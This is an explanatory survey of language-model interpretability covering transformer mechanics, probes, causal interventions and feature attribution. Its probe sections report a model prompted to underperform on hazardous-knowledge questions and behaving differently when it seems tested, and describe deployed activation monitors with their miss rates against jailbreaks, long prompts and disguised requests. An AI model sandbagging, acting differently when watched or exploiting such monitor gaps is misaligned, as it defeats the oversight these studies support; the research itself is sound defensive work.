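# Interpretability and explainability of large language models: what the methods have shown, and how far they reach beyond toy tasks

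## What it means to explain a language model, and what counts as a toy task

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Interpretability is the study of what such a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that engineers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. Training produces billions of numbers but no description of what they do.

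Many researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. When they distinguish the two, according to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model's workings directly, as with a small decision tree. Explainability covers the extra methods that people apply to a model too complex for that. Nobody can understand a large language model directly, so every explanation of one depends on an extra method that can be wrong.

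### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". The expected continuation is "urs", because "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley".

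The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers from a lookup table. In Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open model, the list has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Mistral-7B), each with two parts: an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both parts add their output to the list and leave the old contents in the sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

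Here h(ℓ) is the list for one token after layer ℓ. Such a list is called an activation, or hidden state, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared memory that the blocks update in turn. Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the activation at any layer equals the starting list plus the output of every block so far, so a researcher can ask how much any single block contributed.

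Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head multiplies the activation by three learned matrices to get three shorter lists, the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, entry by entry, and sums the products. It then divides each sum by the square root of the key's length and applies a function called softmax, which turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by a fourth learned matrix. The head thus copies information from the tokens' values, in proportions set by the queries and keys.

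Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 how two heads in a small model work together on prompts like the Dursley one. The first head records in the activation at "urs" that the previous token was "D". At the final "D", a second head in a later layer matches the current token to that record, puts its attention weight on "urs" and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token. Researchers call the second head an induction head.

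The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple non-linear function (the original transformer set every negative number to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to its original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Many neurons take large values for several unrelated concepts. Much recent work therefore looks for features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for a recognisable concept. Each direction is a particular mixture of the 4,096 numbers. Sparse autoencoders are one tool for finding features.

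After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the whole calculation again. A reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred passes, each with a slightly longer input.

### Three questions about one answer

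Someone who asks why the model continued with "urs" may want to know any of three things. The first is what information the activations contain, such as whether the activation at the final "D" already encodes that a surname has begun. Researchers test this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. The second is which parts of the prompt mattered. Feature attribution methods give each token a score, and a good method should score the first "D" and "urs" high and "thin" low. The third is the computation itself, here the two heads and the connection between them. A set of components and connections that together carry out a task is called a circuit.

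Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A high score for "urs" does not show how the model got from that token to its output. Rai and colleagues note that knowing what an activation encodes does not show how the model extracted the information or whether it uses it. Barez and colleagues judge that an account of the computation supports the strongest claims but takes the most work to obtain and is often incomplete.

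### Information that is present but not used

A model can carry information that it does not use. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink that was available at the printing works. A driver planning a route uses only the information about the streets.

To find out what a model depends on, researchers change its activations partway through a computation and observe how the output changes. In ablation, they may delete a direction from the residual stream. In patching, they replace an activation with the one from a different prompt. In steering, they add a direction to push behaviour one way, for example towards refusing a request.

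In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. In models trained on harder variants of the task, a probe recovered depth, the number of brackets open at each position, from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values. Yet deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the single attention connection from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 0.014.

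The experiment shows that the models can do without the depth directions in the residual stream. Further interventions, inside the calculation of queries and keys, suggested that these directions do help determine where attention goes. Yetman explains that a null result of this kind is weak evidence that the directions have no role. If lightning and a grease fire strike a house together, preventing one of them does not save the house. Neural networks have a lot of this kind of redundancy.

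Two-layer models are far simpler than a chatbot, but larger models also show a difference between the information they contain and the information they use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, into the features the probe weighted most. Deleting features that mattered to the probe but little to the model's output flipped 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting features that mattered to both flipped up to 27%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. They also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" after each deletion, to make sure they hadn't merely broken its output.

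*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found something similar for demographic groups. Inside Mistral-7B, the distances between groups such as young Democrats and older Republicans partly matched the distances between those groups' real survey answers. But replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in an image model, where swapping some activations changed the answer although probes could recover little from them.

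When steering along a direction pushes a model towards refusal, it shows that refusal responds to that direction. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The small model with the two heads wrote "urs" because those heads continue any repeated sequence, whether or not the name is famous. A reader may well explain the output by saying that the model has learned about the Harry Potter books, in which a Mr Dursley appears, which is sensible but wrong for this model.

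*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) supplies the standard terms for this difference. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. The paper uses the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason. If the reason is convincing but played no part in the prediction, it may be worse for the judge to have it than to have no reason at all.

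Language models are especially good at producing convincing reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that their training favours plausible explanations of their own answers over faithful ones, and that most evaluations of such explanations tested plausibility as well. Researchers have since developed more tests of faithfulness, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. The tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models. Even for open models, where anyone can print every number in the calculation, there is no independent account of what the numbers mean against which to check an explanation.

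### What makes a task a toy task

Researchers have mostly dealt with this by studying tasks for which such an account exists. A toy task has a short input, a one-word or one-token answer, and a correct account that the researcher knows beforehand. The model is often small as well. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) lists typical examples: predicting the indirect object of a sentence, completing an acronym, deciding whether one year is later than another, or working out whom a pronoun refers to.

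These tasks also make interventions easy to set up. "The keys to the cabinet" calls for "are" and "The key to the cabinet" calls for "is", and the two prompts differ in one word. A researcher can move activations from one run into the other, one component at a time, and see which components change the verb. This helps explain why, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) observes, most detailed circuit analyses have used small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. Most methods for finding circuits still explain the choice of a single token. Scale also makes circuits harder to find, because the search covers combinations of components and each causal test may need thousands of passes through the model.

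Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) took the same tools to a task that somebody might actually care about, in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*. Their agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, browsed live websites and had to choose each action from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions it invented a page element that was not on the list. Almost every convenience of the toy task had gone:

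- The input was long and changed after every step, so no two steps shared a baseline for comparison.
- Matched prompts were not available. When the researchers tried to make them by removing the valid action that the agent had chosen, the agent invented an element in only 38% of cases, and the two runs soon diverged.
- The source of a decision varied. In half of the valid steps the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list.
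- The work was spread over many components. The best adjustment of attention heads and MLPs corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

Other results were better. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted an invented action before the agent had written anything, with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of invented actions and disrupted 7% of valid ones. However, a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the steering effect, so the researchers had a useful way to change the behaviour but only a partial explanation of it.

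### Why a person is a harder target than a fact

The target of an explanation can be simple even when the task is not. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in a prompt changes the correct city from Paris to Rome, and anyone who knows grammar can label a word's part of speech. A user's characteristics can't be swapped so cleanly or labeled so easily, especially those that matter for teaching, such as language proficiency or mastery of a skill.

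Nobody observes mastery directly. Social scientists call such a thing a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains that to measure a construct, they need a statistical model that links it to things they can observe, and they must state and test the model's assumptions. A student's answers are at best an indirect sign of mastery. In an example from *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026), a student with an estimated knowledge of 0.64 gets the next question wrong when the difficulty rises from 0.62 to 0.72. The wrong answer partly reflects the harder question, and the estimate of the student's knowledge keeps rising.

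The evidence of a student's mastery is also scattered. Older systems for estimating mastery assumed a series of answers to separate test items, but in a conversation with a tutor the evidence is "buried in free-form language", as *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) puts it. A hesitation in one message and a misused term six messages later may both bear on the same skill, so a researcher cannot be sure of finding the model's estimate, if it has formed one, at any single token.

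Proficiency is also a matter of degree, so someone has to decide where one level ends and the next begins. Exam grades, teachers' judgements and learners' own estimates are all reasonable measures of proficiency, but they may disagree. A probe that matches one of these measures has learned that measure, including any faults it has.

The probe may have learned something even cruder. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays, found that error frequency alone had a correlation of −0.79 with the proficiency levels raters assigned. A probe could do well on such essays by detecting errors, and its success would not show that the model represents the writer at all. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calls the score that simple cues can achieve the "floor" and argues that a probe's result means little until that floor is known.

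Researchers can turn a model's inference about a user into something like a toy task, but the setting becomes less realistic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studies how a model infers a user's gender, using a method that needs an output token to trace back from. The researchers therefore wrote prompts in which a user mentions a fact, such as a liking for lifting weights, and then asks for the information box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography. They also wrote the start of the model's reply so that the model had to fill in the gender. They describe the dataset as "relatively contrived". In an ordinary conversation, a model may adjust its tone or vocabulary to the user without ever producing a word that names the characteristic.

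## Probes: reading place, board position and truth from activations

Linear probes, which Alain and Bengio introduced in 2016, remain the simplest way to find out what information a model's activations contain. Several of the best-known claims about what language models have learned are based on probes, and at least three AI companies now use them to monitor their models.

### How to train and score a linear probe

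Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. She collects a few thousand statements, labels each one 1 for true or 0 for false, and runs them through the model without changing its parameters. For each statement she saves the activation h at one layer, often at the last token. The probe converts that activation into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

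Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. For Mistral-7B, with 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe has 4,097 values to learn. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average of

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

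where y is the label. The loss is close to zero when p is close to the label, and it grows without limit as the probe becomes confidently wrong. This is ordinary logistic regression, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, call the baseline approach. To predict a quantity such as latitude, the researcher drops σ and fits w · h + b to the numbers directly, usually with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). A shortcut avoids the training loop altogether: subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and use the difference as w.

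The usual explanation for why a weighted sum can recover a concept from an activation is that the activation is itself roughly a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that a plain sum is too simple, because it would not distinguish "the chef saw the actor" from "the actor saw the chef". They propose that each vector combines a concept with its position in a structure, such as "chef" with "subject". Probes they calculated from this formula performed about as well as trained ones in small networks and, in larger models, on short, fixed-form sentences.

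The researcher scores the probe on statements kept out of the training data. For yes-or-no labels, the score may be accuracy or the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For quantities, it is usually R², the share of the variation the probe explains. An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

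### Three claims about what models represent

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers used probes to argue that language models learn something about the world that text describes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave Meta's open Llama-2 models the names of places and used linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the activation at the last token of its name. For places around the world, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 on the 70-billion-parameter one. For locations within New York City, R² was much lower, at 0.22 and 0.36. Because the largest model did best on New York City, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form a spatial model of a single city.

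Li and colleagues (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move places a disc and flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's own. The lists don't record these flips, so the current board has to be worked out from the moves. Probes with a nonlinear layer predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.98, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for linear probes. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had developed a representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then relabelled the discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move, and found that linear probes could read the board much more accurately.

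Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of truth in the activations of Llama-2 models, using true and false statements on subjects including the locations of cities, the relative size of numbers, and translations from Spanish to English. They found directions that separated the true statements from the false ones. A probe trained on one subject often worked on another, which makes it less likely that the probe relied only on the vocabulary of its training subject.

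### Why a high score may mean little

Critics had questioned this kind of evidence before any of these studies appeared. One problem is that a probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict those labels. A probe can do this only by memorising them, so if it succeeds, its good score on a real property, such as part of speech, may come from memorising too. Linear probes have less capacity to memorise than nonlinear ones, which is one reason researchers prefer them. Other researchers obtained high probe accuracy from networks with random parameters, so a good score may not depend on the model's training.

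A probe may also succeed because the input text already contains the answer. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that an activation cannot contain more information about a property than the text the model computed it from. If a place name contains the word "Brooklyn", a probe can locate the place in Brooklyn even if the model has nothing like a map.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, as with the bracket depths. Elazar and colleagues (2021) designed amnesic probing to test whether a model uses a property. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer recover the property. They then let the model continue from the altered activations and measured how much its predictions changed.

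### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In October 2026 Garg proposed a way to put a number on the second of these problems, the input that gives the answer away. The researcher first decides what counts as simple information, such as the spelling of a name. The floor is the best possible score from that information alone, and the ceiling is the best from the full input. For a quantity T and simple information O, the floor is

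floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

that is, the share of the variation in T that disappears once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the probe's result becomes the fraction of the headroom that it recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In practice, the researcher estimates the floor by training ordinary predictors on O, without a language model. Garg first checked the method on small transformers that pooled the results of simulated scientific studies, where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the simulated data became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The noisier data contained less information to find, and the model still found about the same share of it, so the lower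 R² did not indicate a worse representation.

For Othello, Garg described each square by whether anyone had played there, which player had done so and how long ago. This is the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. A predictor trained on these descriptions was right on 0.80 of squares. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg's linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored 0.74:

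U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

So the probe did worse than a method that ignores the main rule of the game. The figure of −0.30 slightly overstates the shortfall because it compares a linear probe with a nonlinear floor. With a linear floor of 0.76, U is −0.07. The conclusion is the same because adding the activations to the description of placed discs did not improve a linear prediction.

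A linear probe can still read the board from Othello-GPT's activations when discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. With those labels, it scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 and recovered 92% of the headroom. The two labellings contain the same facts, but a disc is black if it is mine and I am black, or if it is theirs and they are black. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot express that either-or condition. The black-and-white probe failed because the researchers had labelled the board in a form that the model did not use, so a low probe score does not prove that information is absent.

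With truth, the floor depends on how researchers test the probe. Garg trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the statements. On statements about which number is larger or smaller, they reached 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe that does well when trained and tested on such statements shows almost nothing. Marks and Tegmark's transfer result is much stronger evidence. A classifier trained on the wording of the number statements scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, which is guessing, while the activation probe scored 0.97:

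U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

Some probes transferred less well. A probe trained on statements about cities, then tested on the same statements with "not" inserted, scored 0.75 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.37 on the 70-billion-parameter one. Probes trained on both the plain and the negated city statements scored 0.96 and 0.99, respectively, on negated statements about translations. The evidence therefore supports a direction for truth that carries over to new subjects, provided that the training data is varied enough to separate truth from other differences between the statements.

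In the re-analysis of places, the probes predicted world coordinates much better than spelling alone did, but they did not clearly beat spelling within New York City. Spelling alone predicts world coordinates with an R² of 0.61, since town names tend to look like the language spoken there. For New York City, its R² is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model's score lies inside that interval and the smaller model's lies below it. Borough names and numbers in the strings could account for both scores, so they don't support the suggestion of a city-level map. Gurnee and Tegmark's own check also cast doubt on such a map, because their probes did only slightly better than chance on a borough held out from training.

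| What the linear probe predicts | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of world places (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of US places (R²) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Coordinates within New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Dates of news headlines (R²) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Othello squares: black, white, empty (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs, empty (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
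| Truth, from number statements to translations (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

*Figures from Garg. Those for places, dates and truth are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.*

A fourth re-analysis, of probes for users' personal attributes, found floors almost as high as the published scores.

U depends heavily on which simple information is used to set the floor. If the Othello floor uses only the move number and the position of the square, it drops to 0.62, and U for the same black-and-white probe rises from −0.30 to 0.33. Garg recommends that researchers choose the information before they see any probe scores, and report several floors when no single choice is obvious. Except for Othello, the ceilings of the published studies could not be estimated, so Garg set them to 1, which makes U too low. A stronger predictor might raise the floors, in which case the reported U is too high. When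 the floor is close to the ceiling, a difference of one or two points changes U substantially. Like any probe score, U does not show whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

### From single sentences to real prompts

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues tested whether a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could tell if a prompt came from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. This is a messier distinction than those probed with place names, lists of moves or short factual statements. The probe was the difference between average activations on paired short exchanges in which the model either agreed or denied that it was being evaluated. On a separate collection of test and deployment prompts, it had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length, 0.598 for one that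 counted special characters and 0.517 for random directions.

Those baselines are low. Garg's results suggest that a classifier trained on the words of the prompts might have scored far higher, and Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the probe reacted to structured formatting and to mathematics questions that resemble a benchmark.

They also tested whether the direction affected behaviour. They prompted the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83%. The model's behaviour clearly could depend on whether it appeared to be in a test, but steering along this direction did little to change it, at least at the few strengths they tried.

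### Probes as monitors of deployed models

A company that wants to catch people using its model for cyberattacks needs a working detector more than an account of what the model represents. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model has already computed. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that combining probes with separate classifiers worked better still. By January 2026, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed systems in which a probe screens traffic before a larger model checks it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's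 internal monitoring.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of how such probes fail. The researchers trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They set the alarm threshold on one dataset and tested it on others with longer prompts, conversations that turn malicious only after several messages, or disguised requests (jailbreaks). When choosing the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a monitor that keeps interrupting innocent users is useless.

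The plain linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them harmless code, so the few tokens of the harmful request hardly changed the average score. The probe also missed 70.48% of known jailbreaks, so its miss rate on short attacks was a poor guide to the other two.

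One remedy is to use the highest score of any token instead of the average. One such probe missed none of the long attacks, but it raised an alarm on 82.14% of harmless long prompts, because any one of a million tokens can trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most, and uses the highest average. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of harmless long prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. It still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several messages and 42.46% of requests that a second model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Sending the roughly 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

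Ten months later, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, described a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe works on long sessions in which the model uses tools as well as answering questions. It has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory, so its score at each token can depend on what came earlier. A labelling process run by a language model divided more than 50,000 training sessions into over a million chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data.

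On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text with a prompt describing the policy, caught 72.7%. On whole sessions the two were nearly equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's advantage was in locating the harm, and it came largely from the training labels. When Alfano and colleagues trained a similar probe with one label per session, it was slightly better at identifying harmful sessions but much worse at locating the harmful request within one, scoring 0.641 instead of 0.900, where 0.5 is chance.

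Performance again depended on where the data came from. At a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 92.1% of harmful sessions that an automated attacker had generated for the project, but only 72.7% of those in deployment data. At the 5% threshold, the figures were 97.8% and 92.5%. The probe caught 78.7% of isolated harmful requests from an outside benchmark, and language models reading the text did better when few false alarms were allowed. It raised few false alarms in harmless use, flagging 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some a million tokens long.

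Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already beaten Beam's other safeguards. The share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker in these recordings had no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

Even when a monitor works well, its performance may depend little on the particular computation it reads. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect when a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Each monitor was a small set of extra parameters added to the model, active only after the conversation had ended. Some monitors read activations from the original conversation. Others read activations from an altered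 copy of it, for example one with the whole exchange pasted into a single message, but still had to predict what the model did in the original.

Across four models, monitors with the original activations had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. Monitors with the best of the altered copies came within 0.014 of that. So most of the information the monitors needed was available whenever the same model read roughly the same text, not only in the run where the behaviour occurred. These were simple cases, with one-token answers and no written reasoning. The original activations gave a more notable advantage on examples where paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour, since the meaning of the text is a poor guide to what the model will do in those cases.

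## Feature attribution: which words in the prompt produced the answer

Feature attribution scores the parts of a prompt, from single tokens to whole documents, by how much each contributed to the output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attribution from citation. A citation points to text that supports a statement, while attribution looks for the text that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a sentence and gets a fact wrong, nothing in the prompt supports the error, but a good attribution method should still find the misread sentence.

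### Four ways to score part of a prompt

Suppose a model has to guess whether a user is a parent from a message that mentions the school run (cue A) and a babysitter (cue B). In this invented example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 with neither cue, 0.90 with either cue alone and 0.95 with both. Let v(S) be the probability of "yes" when the prompt keeps only the cues in set S.

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The researcher deletes one part, runs the model again and records the drop:

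LOO(i) = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i)

Each cue scores 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

Gradient methods avoid deleting anything. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a researcher can calculate how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives this rate, the gradient, for every token at once. But the gradient describes only tiny changes to the prompt as it stands. Once a model is nearly certain, more evidence barely moves its output, and an important word can have a small gradient. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input x:

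IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here f is the output, x_i is one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. In practice, software approximates the integral by summing over a few points on the line between the baseline and the input. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, used 20 points, with the end-of-text token as the baseline.

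In the example, let a and b run from 0 (cue absent) to 1 (cue present). The simplest smooth formula that fits all four probabilities is f = 0.50 + 0.40a + 0.40b − 0.35ab. At the full prompt, the gradient for A is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05, the same as the leave-one-out score. Its average along the line from neither cue to both is 0.40 − 0.175 = 0.225. A real model may behave quite differently between the two ends of the line, where the inputs do not correspond to any words.

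Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The researcher adds the parts to the prompt in every possible order, notes how much each one raises the output when it arrives, and takes the average:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of parts that leaves out i, and n is the number of parts. Cue A adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.225. B has the same value, and together they account for the full rise of 0.45. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates these values without trying every order.

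ContextCite fits a simple model to the results of many random deletions. It divides the context into sentences and keeps or drops each one at random. It then measures the probability p that the language model gives to its original response, and repeats this with new random selections. Because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, it converts each p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, and fits

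log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where v_i is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not. The weights w are the scores. The fitting procedure, LASSO, adds a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, so the method can work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one of their examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

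Fitting this formula without the penalty gives each of the two cues a weight of 1.47. The fitted model predicts a probability of 0.59 with neither cue, but the true probability is 0.50. The error arises because a sum adds the same weight for a cue whether or not the other is present, while the second cue actually adds little once the first is there.

### What the numbers mean

Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of deleting only the school run, which would lower the probability by 0.05. But this small score doesn't mean the cue hardly matters. The scores for the two cues add up to 0.10, although together the cues raised the probability by 0.45. A user who wanted to hide being a parent would have to delete both.

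The Shapley value of 0.225 divides the whole rise fairly, but it is not the effect of deleting anything. Deleting A costs 0.05 if B is present and 0.40 if it is absent. Two other imaginary models would give each cue the same Shapley value:

| How the cues combine | Neither | Either alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
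| Each adds the same amount | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.95 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Only both together count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

The Shapley values alone do not show whether deleting a cue would change the answer a lot or hardly at all. Neither score accounts for the 0.50 that remains without the cues, which comes from the rest of the prompt and the model's training.

One remedy is to score the pair as a unit, which gives 0.45 in every row. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when a single group of features is correlated, scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions, and that scores for groups avoid the problem. The researcher still has to work out which words belong together. Retraining can also produce two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on the school run and the other on the babysitter. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked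 proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can be complete, faithful and stable at once.

### Three disputes about attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result than the table shows. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own.

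Suppose a user looks at such a score and tries to decide whether the model responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none. For any sufficiently flexible class of models, the guaranteed performance satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what guessing achieves. The proof works by construction. Bilodeau and colleagues pick any behaviour near the input and any score, then adjust the model's behaviour further away until the method produces that score.

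This is a worst case, and the methods might do better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of tables and images, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tables but not on images.

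A better defence of feature attribution in language models is that the theorem concerns small changes to a feature with many possible values, while a word is either in the prompt or not. Deleting a sentence directly tests what happens without it. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it.

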